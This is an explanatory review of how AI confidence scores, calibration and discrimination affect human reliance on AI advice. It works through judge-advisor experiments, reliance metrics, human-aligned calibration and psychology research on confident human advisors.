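# Numeric confidence scores and their effect on reliance in AI-assisted decisions

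## What a confidence score is and how reliance on it is measured

A confidence score is a number that an AI system gives with an answer as the probability that the answer is correct. AI systems now give advice on forecasts, medical diagnoses and legal questions, but a person often still makes the final decision. The score is meant to help that person decide whether to follow the advice. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction run experiments to test whether it does.

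Suppose a woman must judge from a short profile whether a 50-year-old manager earns more than $50,000 a year. She thinks he does not, but an AI system predicts that he does, with a confidence score of 83%. Whether she should change her mind depends partly on her self-confidence, meaning her estimate of the chance that she is right. It also depends on whether answers marked 83% are right about 83% of the time, and on whether the system gives lower scores to the answers it gets wrong.

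### Where the number comes from

For a classifier, a program that sorts cases into fixed classes, the confidence score is normally the probability it computes for its top class. A neural network first produces one raw value per class. The softmax function then raises the constant e to each raw value and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the outputs add up to one. With raw values of 1.6 for "above $50,000" and 0 for "below", the exponentials are 4.95 and 1, and the top class gets 4.95 / 5.95, or 83%. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) explains that simpler classifiers such as logistic regression also produce class probabilities directly. Developers can also approximate confidence by checking how far several versions of a model agree.

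A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe how developers multiply these probabilities to get a score for the whole answer, often with a correction for length. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 give a score of 0.65 when multiplied, but 0.87 after the correction. Both scores reflect the probability of that exact wording, so a correct answer that could be worded in many ways can score low on each.

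The alternative is to ask the model for a percentage. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that, for models that reason at length before they answer, the meaning of the percentage depends on when it is requested. A percentage given before the reasoning estimates the model's chance of solving the question, while one given afterwards estimates the chance that its answer is right. Users usually see only the text, which may include a stated percentage or a hedging phrase but not the token probabilities. A model can have good token probabilities and poor stated percentages, or the reverse.

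A confidence score for a single case differs from a system's overall accuracy. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) trained a conventional machine-learning model on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The model was right on 84% of a test set, but its scores for individual people ranged from 50% to 100%. The 84% figure does not show for which people the model was close to guessing. Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. The researchers drew equal numbers of trials from each ten-point band of scores, which brought in more hard cases, and the model was right on 75% of those trials. The accuracy users are told (stated accuracy) can therefore differ from the accuracy they see for themselves (observed accuracy).

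### Calibration and discrimination

An AI is calibrated when its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives 80% confidence are correct. Softmax does not guarantee this. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared an old 5-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one and found that the deeper network was more accurate, but its scores were well above its accuracy. An AI is overconfident if its scores are too high on average, as in this case, and underconfident if they are too low.

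The usual summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by score, take the gap between average score and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|

Suppose an AI gives ten answers a score of 90% and gets seven right, and gives another ten a score of 60% and gets six right. Its expected calibration error is 10/20 × |0.7 − 0.9| + 10/20 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.10. All of this error comes from the answers scored at 90%, where the AI is overconfident. But the formula discards the direction of each gap, so an underconfident AI could have the same error. The result also depends on how the researcher groups the scores into bins.

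A confidence score can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being useful. If an AI is right 75% of the time and attaches 75% to every answer, its ECE is zero. But a user would see the same score on right and wrong answers, and would learn nothing about a particular case beyond the system's overall accuracy. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of language models on scientific questions, reports something close to this in practice. Scores can collapse into a narrow range, and if that range is near the model's average accuracy, the ECE stays deceptively low.

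The constant score lacks discrimination, the degree to which scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists call the same property metacognitive sensitivity. It is commonly measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet in which you draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher score. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The twenty answers above include 13 right and 7 wrong ones, which makes 91 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 28 pairs, the wrong one in 18, and 45 are ties, so the AUROC is 0.55. Those scores would help a user very little, which an ECE of 0.10 does not show.

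Scores can also discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers but be badly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who assigns 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. A user who took the 99% at face value would trust answers that were all wrong. Li and Steyvers note that developers can often fix poor calibration after training by rescaling the scores, but improving discrimination usually requires changing the model. Rescaling can lower 99% to 10%, but two answers that had the same score before will still have the same score afterward.

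Users can seldom look up either property. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey.

### One trial of an experiment

Most experiments on reliance use the judge-advisor design, in which a person answers a question, sees advice, and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, credits the design to a 1995 paper by the psychologists Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley.

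In the income study by Zhang and colleagues, 72 people recruited on the online work platform Mechanical Turk predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. In each trial, the participant saw a table with eight facts about the person, such as age, occupation and weekly hours. Beside each fact was the number of people out of ten with that attribute who earned that much. The participant then entered a prediction. In the version closest to ordinary AI advice, the screen next showed the AI's prediction and, for some participants, its confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model is correct on similar individuals. If the two predictions differed, the participant picked one as the final answer. If they matched, the program recorded the shared prediction. The participant then learned whether each prediction was right, and gained 5 cents for a correct final answer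 or lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Each participant did 20 practice trials and 40 that counted.

When a participant ends on the AI's answer, her first answer lets researchers tell whether the advice changed her mind or she already agreed with it. Asking for a first answer makes the study somewhat less realistic, since many working systems show their answer before the user has formed one.

### Measures of reliance

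A hypothetical set of 100 such trials illustrates each measure. The person is right 65 times before seeing the advice, and the AI is right 75 times, matching the average accuracies in the income study.

| Who is right before the advice | Trials | Person switches to the AI's answer | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | no disagreement | 50 |
| Only the AI | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Only the person | 15 | 5 | 10 |
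| Neither | 10 | no disagreement | 0 |
| All trials | 100 | 20 | 75 |

The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. The agreement rate is the share of all trials in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. Suppose a person and an AI initially agree on 60 of 100 trials, and the person switches to the AI's answer on 20 of the other 40. The switch rate is 50%, but the agreement rate is 80% because it includes the 60 trials on which they already agreed. A person who ignored the AI would still have an agreement rate of 60%. The agreement rate therefore overstates the AI's influence, especially on easier tasks, where people and AI both tend to be right. Zhang and colleagues report both rates but treat switching as the stricter test. When the task is to estimate a quantity, researchers use a graded measure called the weight of advice.

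Neither rate shows whether the person followed the AI in the right cases. To measure that, researchers distinguish over-reliance (following wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). In the table, the person switches from a correct answer to a wrong one 5 times and keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice 10 times.

Joint accuracy is the accuracy of the final decisions, 75% in this run. That beats the person alone but only equals the AI alone, so the pair falls short of complementary performance, which requires joint accuracy above both. A second person with the same starting answers might switch in 20 of the 25 cases where only the AI is right and in none of the 15 where only she is. Her switch rate would still be 50% and her agreement rate 80%, but her joint accuracy would be 85%. A third person who switched to the AI's answer at every disagreement would reach 75%,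 the same as the first, without exercising any judgment. Schoeffer and colleagues make the general point in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that blindly following the AI more often can raise accuracy without any better ability to tell right advice from wrong, and that two interventions can produce the same gain in accuracy through very different effects on reliance.

An overall score for "appropriate reliance" can rise because people judge AI advice better or because they more often follow an AI that is mostly right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding written explanations to AI advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following the AI did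 not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

The most direct behavioural measure for confidence scores is trust calibration, which means relying on the AI more when it is more likely to be right. Zhang and colleagues measured it by computing the switch rate for each ten-point band of scores. If people use the score, the rate should rise from the lowest band to the highest.

### Trust on a questionnaire

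Trust and reliance are different. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Many studies ask participants about trust but draw conclusions about reliance. Others ask people to predict their own behaviour. For example, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared two decision-support interfaces for industrial tasks and measured "intended reliance", the stated willingness to rely on a system for later decisions.

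People's reports of how much they rely on an AI are a weak guide to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' reported reliance on the AI had a correlation of 0.425 with their tendency to follow its recommendations, so it accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Reported and actual reliance can differ because a person may distrust a system but have no better option, or may like a system because it tends to share her opinions.

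### How far the measures differ

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, most from 2023 to 2025, selected from 729 search results. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 8 under-reliance, 8 agreement and 8 switching. Nine used two rates from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer and colleagues, 2023), one for following correct advice and one for overriding wrong advice, and a tenth used only the first. The review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these cruder measures are probably more common in the wider literature than in this sample. Twenty of the experiments used lay participants, and seven simulated the AI.

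Researchers calculate over-reliance in different ways. One approach in the review counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice, including cases where the person had made the same mistake unaided. In the table above, the final answer is wrong in 15 of the 25 trials with wrong advice, or 60%. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, which gives 5 of 15, or 33%. A formula in the review's appendix divides the same 5 trials by all 40 disagreements and gives 12.5%. All three rates describe the same person's behaviour, so two studies could report 12.5% and 60% even if their participants behaved identically.

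Definitions also differ on whether sensibly following advice that turns out to be wrong counts as over-reliance. Counting by outcome treats any wrong advice that a person follows as over-reliance. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) hold that people should ideally reject the system whenever it is wrong, but their working definition of appropriate reliance is using it when it is more accurate than humans. Suppose a calibrated AI marks 100 answers "83%" and a person has a 60% chance of getting each one right alone. Following all 100 is sensible, though about 17 will be wrong. Counting by outcome classifies those 17 cases as over-reliance, while the working definition of He and colleagues classifies all 100 as appropriate reliance.

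## How much a confidence score could improve a decision in theory

A person who must choose between her own answer and an AI's will be most accurate if she knows how likely each is to be right in every case and takes the likelier one. The value of a confidence score therefore depends on how it compares with her own chance of being right.

### Following whoever is more likely to be right

Suppose a calibrated AI gives half of all cases a confidence score of 90% and the other half 60%. A person working alone gets 80% of the first half right and 55% of the second. The AI is more accurate in both halves, so she should follow it every time, which would make her right 75% of the time. If she instead takes the 60% score as a warning and uses her own judgment in those cases, her trust calibration improves, because she relies on the AI more where it is more likely to be right. But her accuracy falls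 to (90% + 55%) / 2, or 72.5%.

The result reverses if she is better at the cases the AI finds hard. If she gets 70% of the second half right, trusting herself there and the AI on the first half gives (90% + 70%) / 2, or 80%. This is complementary performance, because she and the AI would each reach only 75% alone. If her errors are independent of the AI's, then in every 100 cases scored at 60% she corrects 28 that the AI gets wrong, but also gets 18 wrong that the AI gets right.

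Li and Steyvers express the rule as a switch point, the score at which the AI's actual accuracy equals the person's. The person should keep their own answer below that score and take the AI's at or above it. With a calibrated AI, the switch point equals the person's own chance of being right. If an overconfident AI's "80%" answers are right 70% of the time, a person who is also right 70% of the time should switch at 80%. A miscalibrated score can therefore be as useful as a calibrated one to someone who has learned how accurate the AI is at each score, as long as higher scores still go with higher accuracy.

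### Combining two opinions

On a yes/no question a person can also merge the two opinions into one probability. If they rest on independent evidence, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the correct method is to add their log-odds:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

log-odds(merged) = log-odds(AI) + log-odds(person)

Suppose the AI gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and the person gives answer B a probability of 0.6, which means 0.4 for A. The log-odds for A are 0.85 from the AI and −0.41 from the person. Their sum is 0.44, which is a probability of about 0.61 for A.

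The merged answer is A, the same answer she would reach by following the more confident party. The two methods always agree when there are two opinions and two possible answers. Merging gives her a better idea of how sure to be, which matters when one mistake is worse than the other. If wrongly choosing A is twice as bad as wrongly choosing B, she should choose A only when its probability is above two-thirds. The AI's 0.7 alone would justify choosing A, but the merged 0.61 does not.

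If A is the right answer in most cases of this kind, both opinions probably take that into account already, and adding their log-odds counts it twice. Subtracting the log-odds of the base rate once corrects this. Shared evidence is harder to correct for. If a doctor and an AI each give a diagnosis a probability of 0.7, adding their log-odds gives 0.84. But if both base their opinion on the same shadow on a scan, the second opinion adds nothing new and the probability should stay at 0.7. A doctor who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation will be overconfident. If the two disagree about the shadow, at least one of them has misread it, and she can't work out which from the formula.

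### Why calibration is not enough

A calibrated AI that attaches the same 75% to every answer can even do harm. Suppose the person from the example, who gets 80% of the first half right and 70% of the second, knows these figures and follows whichever confidence is higher, hers or the AI's. The AI is still right 90% of the time in the first half and 60% in the second, but it now shows 75% throughout. In the first half she trusts herself and gets 80%, when the AI would have given her 90%. In the second half she follows the AI and gets 60%. Her overall accuracy is 70%, lower than the 75% she or the AI would reach alone, although her confidence and the AI's are both calibrated. This happens because she can tell the halves apart, while the AI's 75% is correct on average but wrong in each half.

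Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove a more general result about yes-or-no decisions. In their model, the person and the AI each state a probability that the right answer is yes, so an AI that predicts "no" with 70% confidence has 30% confidence in yes. They call a decision policy rational if it never switches from yes to no when the person's and the AI's confidence in yes both stay the same or rise. They show that in some situations, even with a perfectly calibrated AI, every rational policy falls short of the best possible one.

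Their smallest construction has three levels of confidence for each party and six equally common combinations of those levels. The table illustrates it with invented probabilities. Each cell gives the share of cases in which the right answer is yes.

| Person's confidence in yes | AI's confidence 40% | AI's confidence 50% | AI's confidence 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | does not occur | does not occur |
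| 50% | 20% | 80% | does not occur |
| 60% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The cells in each column average to the AI's confidence and those in each row to the person's, so both are calibrated. The best policy is to answer yes in the cells marked 80% and no in those marked 20%, which is right 80% of the time. But in the middle column, that means answering yes when the person's confidence is 50% and no when it rises to 60%, which no sensible user would do. A rational user does best by answering yes in all the 80% cells and also in the 20% cell of the middle column. She is then right 70% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI or the person alone, so she gets half of the possible gain.

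This can happen because the person often has information that the AI lacks. The AI's score is then an average over cases that the AI can't distinguish but the person can, even if the score is the exact probability given the AI's data. The proof shows that such situations exist, but not that they are common, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call their constructions very stylised.

They instead propose a property called human-alignment. It requires that if the person and the AI are both at least as confident of yes in one case as in another, yes is at least as likely in the first case. When this always holds, some rational policy is also the best policy. When it holds approximately, and a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, some rational policy has accuracy at most 2.5α below the best possible, where α measures the degree of misalignment.

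Developers can achieve alignment through multicalibration, which here means calibrating the score separately within each level of the user's own confidence. In the table, the AI would display the number inside the cell instead of the one at the head of the column, and the user would do best by answering yes at 80% and no at 20%. The system must ask for the user's confidence before it shows its score, and the developer needs enough past decisions at each confidence level to calibrate the score.

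As a first check, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans from a dataset that Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues published in 2022. Participants dated paintings, spotted sarcasm, recognised cities and judged incomes from census data. The advice came from noisy averages of other people's judgments, not from a modern AI model. Alignment was closest in the cities task, the only one in which participants with advice separated yes cases from no cases better than the advice alone did. In the census income task, where alignment was worst, participants with advice only matched the advice alone. But the four tasks differ in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez ask readers to treat the result with caution.

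### The card-game experiment

*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later controlled test in which 703 people recruited online each played 24 rounds of a card game. In each round, the computer picked one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards and showed the participant 21 cards from the pile. The participant stated their confidence that the picked card was red and guessed its colour. They then saw a simulated AI's confidence that it was red and could revise both answers. Each correct final guess won a point and each wrong one lost a point, with each point worth £0.12.

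The AI was calibrated by design. For each score there were two piles, one with more red cards than the score implied and one with equally many fewer. A score of 8/13, for example, corresponds to 40 red cards, so one pile had more than 40 and the other fewer. The experimenters varied alignment through the choice of the 21 cards, without touching the AI's score:

- A random group saw cards drawn without bias.
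- An exaggerated group saw cards that overstated the gap between the pile and the AI's score. If the pile was redder than the score, the odds of drawing red were four times higher than without bias.
- A masked group saw cards with the opposite bias, so a pile that was redder than the AI's score looked less red than it was. Alignment was worst here, because at a given AI score lower confidence in red tended to go with a redder pile.
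- A realigned group saw the same kind of cards as the masked group, but the experimenters had multicalibrated the AI's score with data from 302 of the recruits.

The average alignment error was 0.0003 in the random group, 0.0007 in the exaggerated group and 0.0069 in the masked group. Realignment reduced the masked group's error to 0.0024. The groups ranked differently on ordinary calibration. In the preprint by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), the measured expected calibration error was lowest in the masked group (0.036), followed by the random group (0.055) and the exaggerated group (0.090).

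Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez counted a guess as right if it matched the majority colour of the pile, because the colour of the picked card depends partly on chance. When participants' first guess was wrong, the final guesses of the random and exaggerated groups were right at least 15 percentage points more often than those of the masked group, but when the first guess was right, they were right 1 to 2 points less often.

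The 15-point gap probably overstates the effect of alignment, because changing the cards also changed which rounds people got wrong. When the biased cards misled participants about the majority colour, the AI's score was always on the correct side in the exaggerated group but could be on either side in the masked group. The AI therefore had more chances to correct people in the exaggerated group. Limiting the comparison to rounds with a wrong first guess does not remove this difference. The theoretical limit on rational users does not explain the gap either, because Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that it was nearly the same in all groups.

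Comparing the masked and realigned groups is cleaner because they saw the same kind of cards and differed only in the AI's score. Realignment raised the share of correct final guesses by about 2 percentage points, whether the first guess was right or wrong. The evidence for this increase was strong in rounds where the first guess was right but weak in the others. This is a small benefit for a procedure that needed 302 extra participants. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suggest that finer calibration might achieve more, but they have not tested it.

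Alignment might matter more over a long period of use. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that under perfect alignment the best policy is a single cut-off on the AI's score for each level of the user's own confidence. If the user has four confidence levels and the AI has ten, the user has to learn four cut-offs instead of the best decision for each of forty combinations. The paper also bounds regret, the total shortfall against the best policy over T decisions. In general, no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(H × B × T), where H and B are the numbers of confidence levels for the human and the AI. With perfect alignment, a simple algorithm achieves √(H × T × log T), which does not depend on the number of AI levels.

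They then ran learning algorithms on the card-game data and on the four older tasks. Even though alignment was imperfect, algorithms that looked for cut-offs learned faster than one that treated each combination separately, except on the census task, where a higher AI score did not reliably mean a higher chance of yes. The algorithms had perfect records of past outcomes, so we can't infer from these results how fast people would learn.

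### When a less accurate AI helps more

An AI's discrimination, or how well its confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones, can matter more than its accuracy. A person who is right 55% of the time might have a choice of two AIs. The first is right 66% of the time but its scores carry no information, so she should always follow it, which makes her right 66% of the time too. The second is right only 55% of the time but has perfect discrimination, so she can follow it whenever it is right and rely on herself in the other 45% of cases. If her errors are independent of the AI's, she will be right 55% + 45% × 55%, or about 80%, of the time.

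Li and Steyvers derive the general formula for a person who always uses the best switch point:

joint accuracy = h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = [log-odds(h) − log-odds(a)] / d − d / 2

Here h is the person's chance of being right, a is the AI's accuracy, and d is the distance between the AI's average scores for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations on the log-odds scale. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers with scores below the switch point, and Φ(r + d) is the corresponding share of its wrong answers. The first part of the formula covers the cases where she keeps her own answer, and the second covers the right answers she takes from the AI.

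The formula also shows that discrimination doesn't help when even the AI's least confident answers are more likely to be right than the person's. In that case she does best by always following the AI, so the result depends only on the AI's accuracy.

Li and Steyvers tested the theory in 2025 with 110 people recruited online. Each participant watched 100 three-second animations of moving dots and named the most common of four colours. In a judge-advisor design, each person received answers and confidence scores from one of five simulated AIs. Before advice, participants were right 55% of the time on average. The table compares their accuracy after advice with the formula's result for someone who has a 55% chance of being right on every trial.

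| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination (AUROC) | Joint accuracy by the formula | Joint accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

Better discrimination raised joint accuracy by 11 percentage points with no change in the AI's own accuracy. The AI that was right 55% of the time helped people more than three of the four AIs that were right 66% of the time did. Participants' accuracy came fairly close to what the formula predicts. The formula is not a strict ceiling, because it treats self-confidence as constant, and a person who knows which animations she saw clearly could do better.

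The conditions were favourable, because participants had immediate feedback on 100 similar trials and an AUROC of 0.99 is far higher than most real systems achieve. Developers may also seldom have to choose between accuracy and discrimination. Li and Steyvers examined 102 variants of open language models from older families such as Llama-2 and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and discrimination on a reading test, although a few variants combined low accuracy with good discrimination.

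### What the theory predicts

These arguments lead to predictions that experiments can check:

- Showing scores will raise joint accuracy above the AI's own only if people beat the AI in some identifiable group of cases, such as those with low scores. Researchers can look for such a group by comparing unaided accuracy with the AI's in each band of scores. If there is none, people may follow the AI more at high scores than at low ones and still gain nothing. The income experiment by Zhang and colleagues allows this comparison.
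- Among equally accurate AIs, the one with better discrimination will help more, and the advantage will shrink as users' own accuracy falls.
- Rescaling scores without changing their order will affect people who take the numbers at face value. It will matter less to those who have had enough feedback to find their own switch point. Experiments that deliberately make an AI overconfident or underconfident bear on this.
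- Calibrating scores within each level of the user's self-confidence will help more than calibrating them overall, provided that the AI's accuracy at a given score varies with that self-confidence.
- When a person and an AI use the same evidence, agreement between them will raise her confidence in the final answer by more than its accuracy justifies.

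## How people use the confidence of human advisors

Psychologists studied how people respond to confident human advisors before AI systems displayed confidence scores, and researchers studying AI advice have borrowed many of their methods and hypotheses. Human advisors usually express confidence with a phrase such as "I'm sure", and sometimes with a percentage. People tend to take confidence as a sign of competence, but they think less of an advisor once they see that the confidence was unwarranted.

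### Weight of advice

When the answer is a quantity, researchers measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a man guesses from a photograph that someone weighs 150 pounds. An advisor says 170, and he settles on 165. He has moved 15 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.75. It would be 0 if he had kept his first estimate and 1 if he had adopted the advice. If he had moved away from the advice, to 145, it would be −0.25.

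Researchers differ in how they handle such moves. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) keeps the minus sign and caps the values at −1 and 1. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) ignores the direction of each move, so the man who went down to 145 would count as slightly persuaded.

If a person's estimate and an advisor's are equally good and their errors are independent, the best weight to give the advice is 0.5, which averages the two. People usually give advice less weight than it deserves. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* compared 46 people with a statistical ideal and found that the influence of advice stayed below 0.5 even when the advisor was more competent than they were. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two common explanations. People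 may stay too close to the first number they thought of, and they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the advisor's.

### The confidence heuristic

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisors who each gave the probability that various stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and might say 90% where the first said 70%. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. The advisors' confidence also affected how knowledgeable the students thought each advisor was and, in the third experiment, how many correct predictions they believed each had made. Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic" for the assumption that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often.

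It is sometimes reasonable to assume that a more confident advisor is more accurate. Janet Sniezek and Lyn Van Swol (2001) studied real advisors who stated their own confidence, and found that people trusted the confident ones more and were more willing to take their advice. Sah and colleagues point out that the advisors' confidence in those experiments was correlated with their accuracy. The advisors also earned a reward when the person they advised was right, and both parties knew this. Price and Stone instead set the advisors' confidence independently of their accuracy.

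Studies that find a preference for confident advisors usually ask yes-or-no questions. When the answer is yes, an advisor who says 95% is closer to the truth than one who says 60%, so some of the preference for the confident advisor may be a preference for closer answers. Asking advisors to estimate a quantity avoids this problem, because an advisor can name the exact weight of a person in a photograph and still be unsure of it.

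Not everyone takes higher confidence as a sign of greater expertise. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisors who made several predictions could also seem more expert by varying their confidence more, even if their average confidence fell. Advisors who are more confident when they are right would show this variation, but so would advisors whose confidence varied at random.

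### When confidence proves unwarranted

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested what happens when a confident witness makes a mistake. Jarrett (2007) describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript about a campus theft. The key witness either was absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain. In half the versions, the witness also got a detail wrong, placing the thief's departure an hour and a half too early.

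Students found the confident witness more credible when there was no error, but the uncertain witness more credible when there was one. An uncertain prosecution witness who made an error was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident one who made none. Each version had only about 12 readers, so these comparisons are rough.

In the second experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants believed the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and then found the unconfident witness more credible. The mistakes had nothing to do with the accident, so participants were treating one unwarranted claim as evidence about the witness's other claims.

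MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) argue that people treat confidence as a valid sign of accuracy only until they have evidence of how well the two match in a particular witness. Using that evidence seems to take attention. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment with two witnesses who were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other was confident only when right. Adults later believed the witness who had been confident only when right. Five- and six-year-olds believed the one who had been confident both times, and so did adults whose attention was divided.

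### Who checks an advisor's record

In Tenney's experiments, participants could not miss the evidence of error and did not have to work to get it. Sah and colleagues varied how easy that evidence was to get. Their participants, mostly students, estimated people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. They then saw an advisor's estimate with a confidence percentage and could revise their own. More accurate estimates earned more tickets in a lottery with $100 prizes.

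In the first study, each of 184 participants had one of four fictional advisors. The advisor's confidence averaged either 95% or 30%, and the advisor was either right or wrong on all of the first five photographs. Participants learned the correct weight after each photograph. The average weight of advice was 0.84 for accurate advisors and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, while confidence made no reliable difference. These are high values for research on advice, perhaps because the experimenters said the advisor had seen a full-body picture.

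Confidence affected how credible participants found the advisors. On a five-point scale, inaccurate advisors scored 2.23 if they were confident and 2.84 if they were not. Accurate advisors scored 4.00 if they were confident and 3.67 if they were not. Unwarranted confidence lowered an advisor's credibility but did not measurably change how far people followed the advice.

The second study, with 377 participants and five photographs, compared free feedback on the advisor's accuracy, no feedback, and feedback that participants had to buy.

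| Feedback on the advisor | Weight of advice, confident advisor | Weight of advice, unconfident advisor | Effect of the advisor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 if accurate, 0.53 if inaccurate |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 if accurate, 0.79 if inaccurate |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | no reliable difference |

When people received free feedback, the advisors' accuracy affected how much people relied on them, and the difference in reliance between confident and unconfident advisors could have been due to chance. Without feedback, people relied on confidence and could not tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones.

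When participants could buy feedback to check their advisor, only 44% ever did. Those with a confident advisor were less likely to buy it at least once (35%) than those with an unconfident one (53%). Among participants who never bought feedback, the weight of advice was 0.83 for confident advisors and 0.42 for unconfident ones. Among buyers, it was about the same for both (0.67 and 0.68), although people who buy feedback may differ from those who don't in other ways.

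Feedback on one photograph cost one lottery ticket, half of what a perfect estimate earned. It arrived only after the participant had given a final answer, so it could help only with later photographs, of which there were at most four. Declining to buy it may have been sensible, so the study doesn't show that people would neglect a record that cost little or stayed useful for longer.

### Advice that admits uncertainty

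People can prefer confident advisors without disliking advice that comes with a probability. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants forecast uncertain events with the help of advice. Participants rated advisors who said they were "not sure" below confident ones, but they did not mark down advisors who gave a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisors, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. However, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, participants disliked it when a confident-seeming advisor added "probably".

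An advisor can say with complete assurance that an event has a 70% chance of happening, and people seem to judge that assurance separately from the probability. A confidence score is more like the stated probability than like the statement "I'm not sure".

Those studies measured opinions of the advice, but Gaertig and Simmons (2023) measured whether people followed it, in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In most of them, people predicted the total score or number of hits in upcoming sports games and then saw a statistical model's best guess. Some also saw a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points, with a best guess of 45. In the studies that asked people to choose between their own prediction and the advice, seeing the interval made them about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the advice. The effect was in the same direction in nine of the ten sports studies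 but was statistically significant in only five.

Admitting uncertainty by giving an interval made advice slightly more persuasive, whether the advice was good or random. The interval had the same width for every game within a study, so participants could not use it to judge which predictions to trust. The result therefore does not show that admitting uncertainty helps people choose when to follow advice.

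### Judging an advisor without feedback

People often have to decide whether to trust an advisor before they learn who was right, if they ever do. One clue is how often the advisor agrees with them. If there are two possible answers and the two parties' errors are independent, the rate is:

agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A woman who is right 70% of the time will agree on 62% of questions with an advisor who is right 80% of the time, and on 54% with an advisor who is right 60% of the time. A 20-point difference in the advisors' accuracy therefore produces only an 8-point difference in how often they agree with her.

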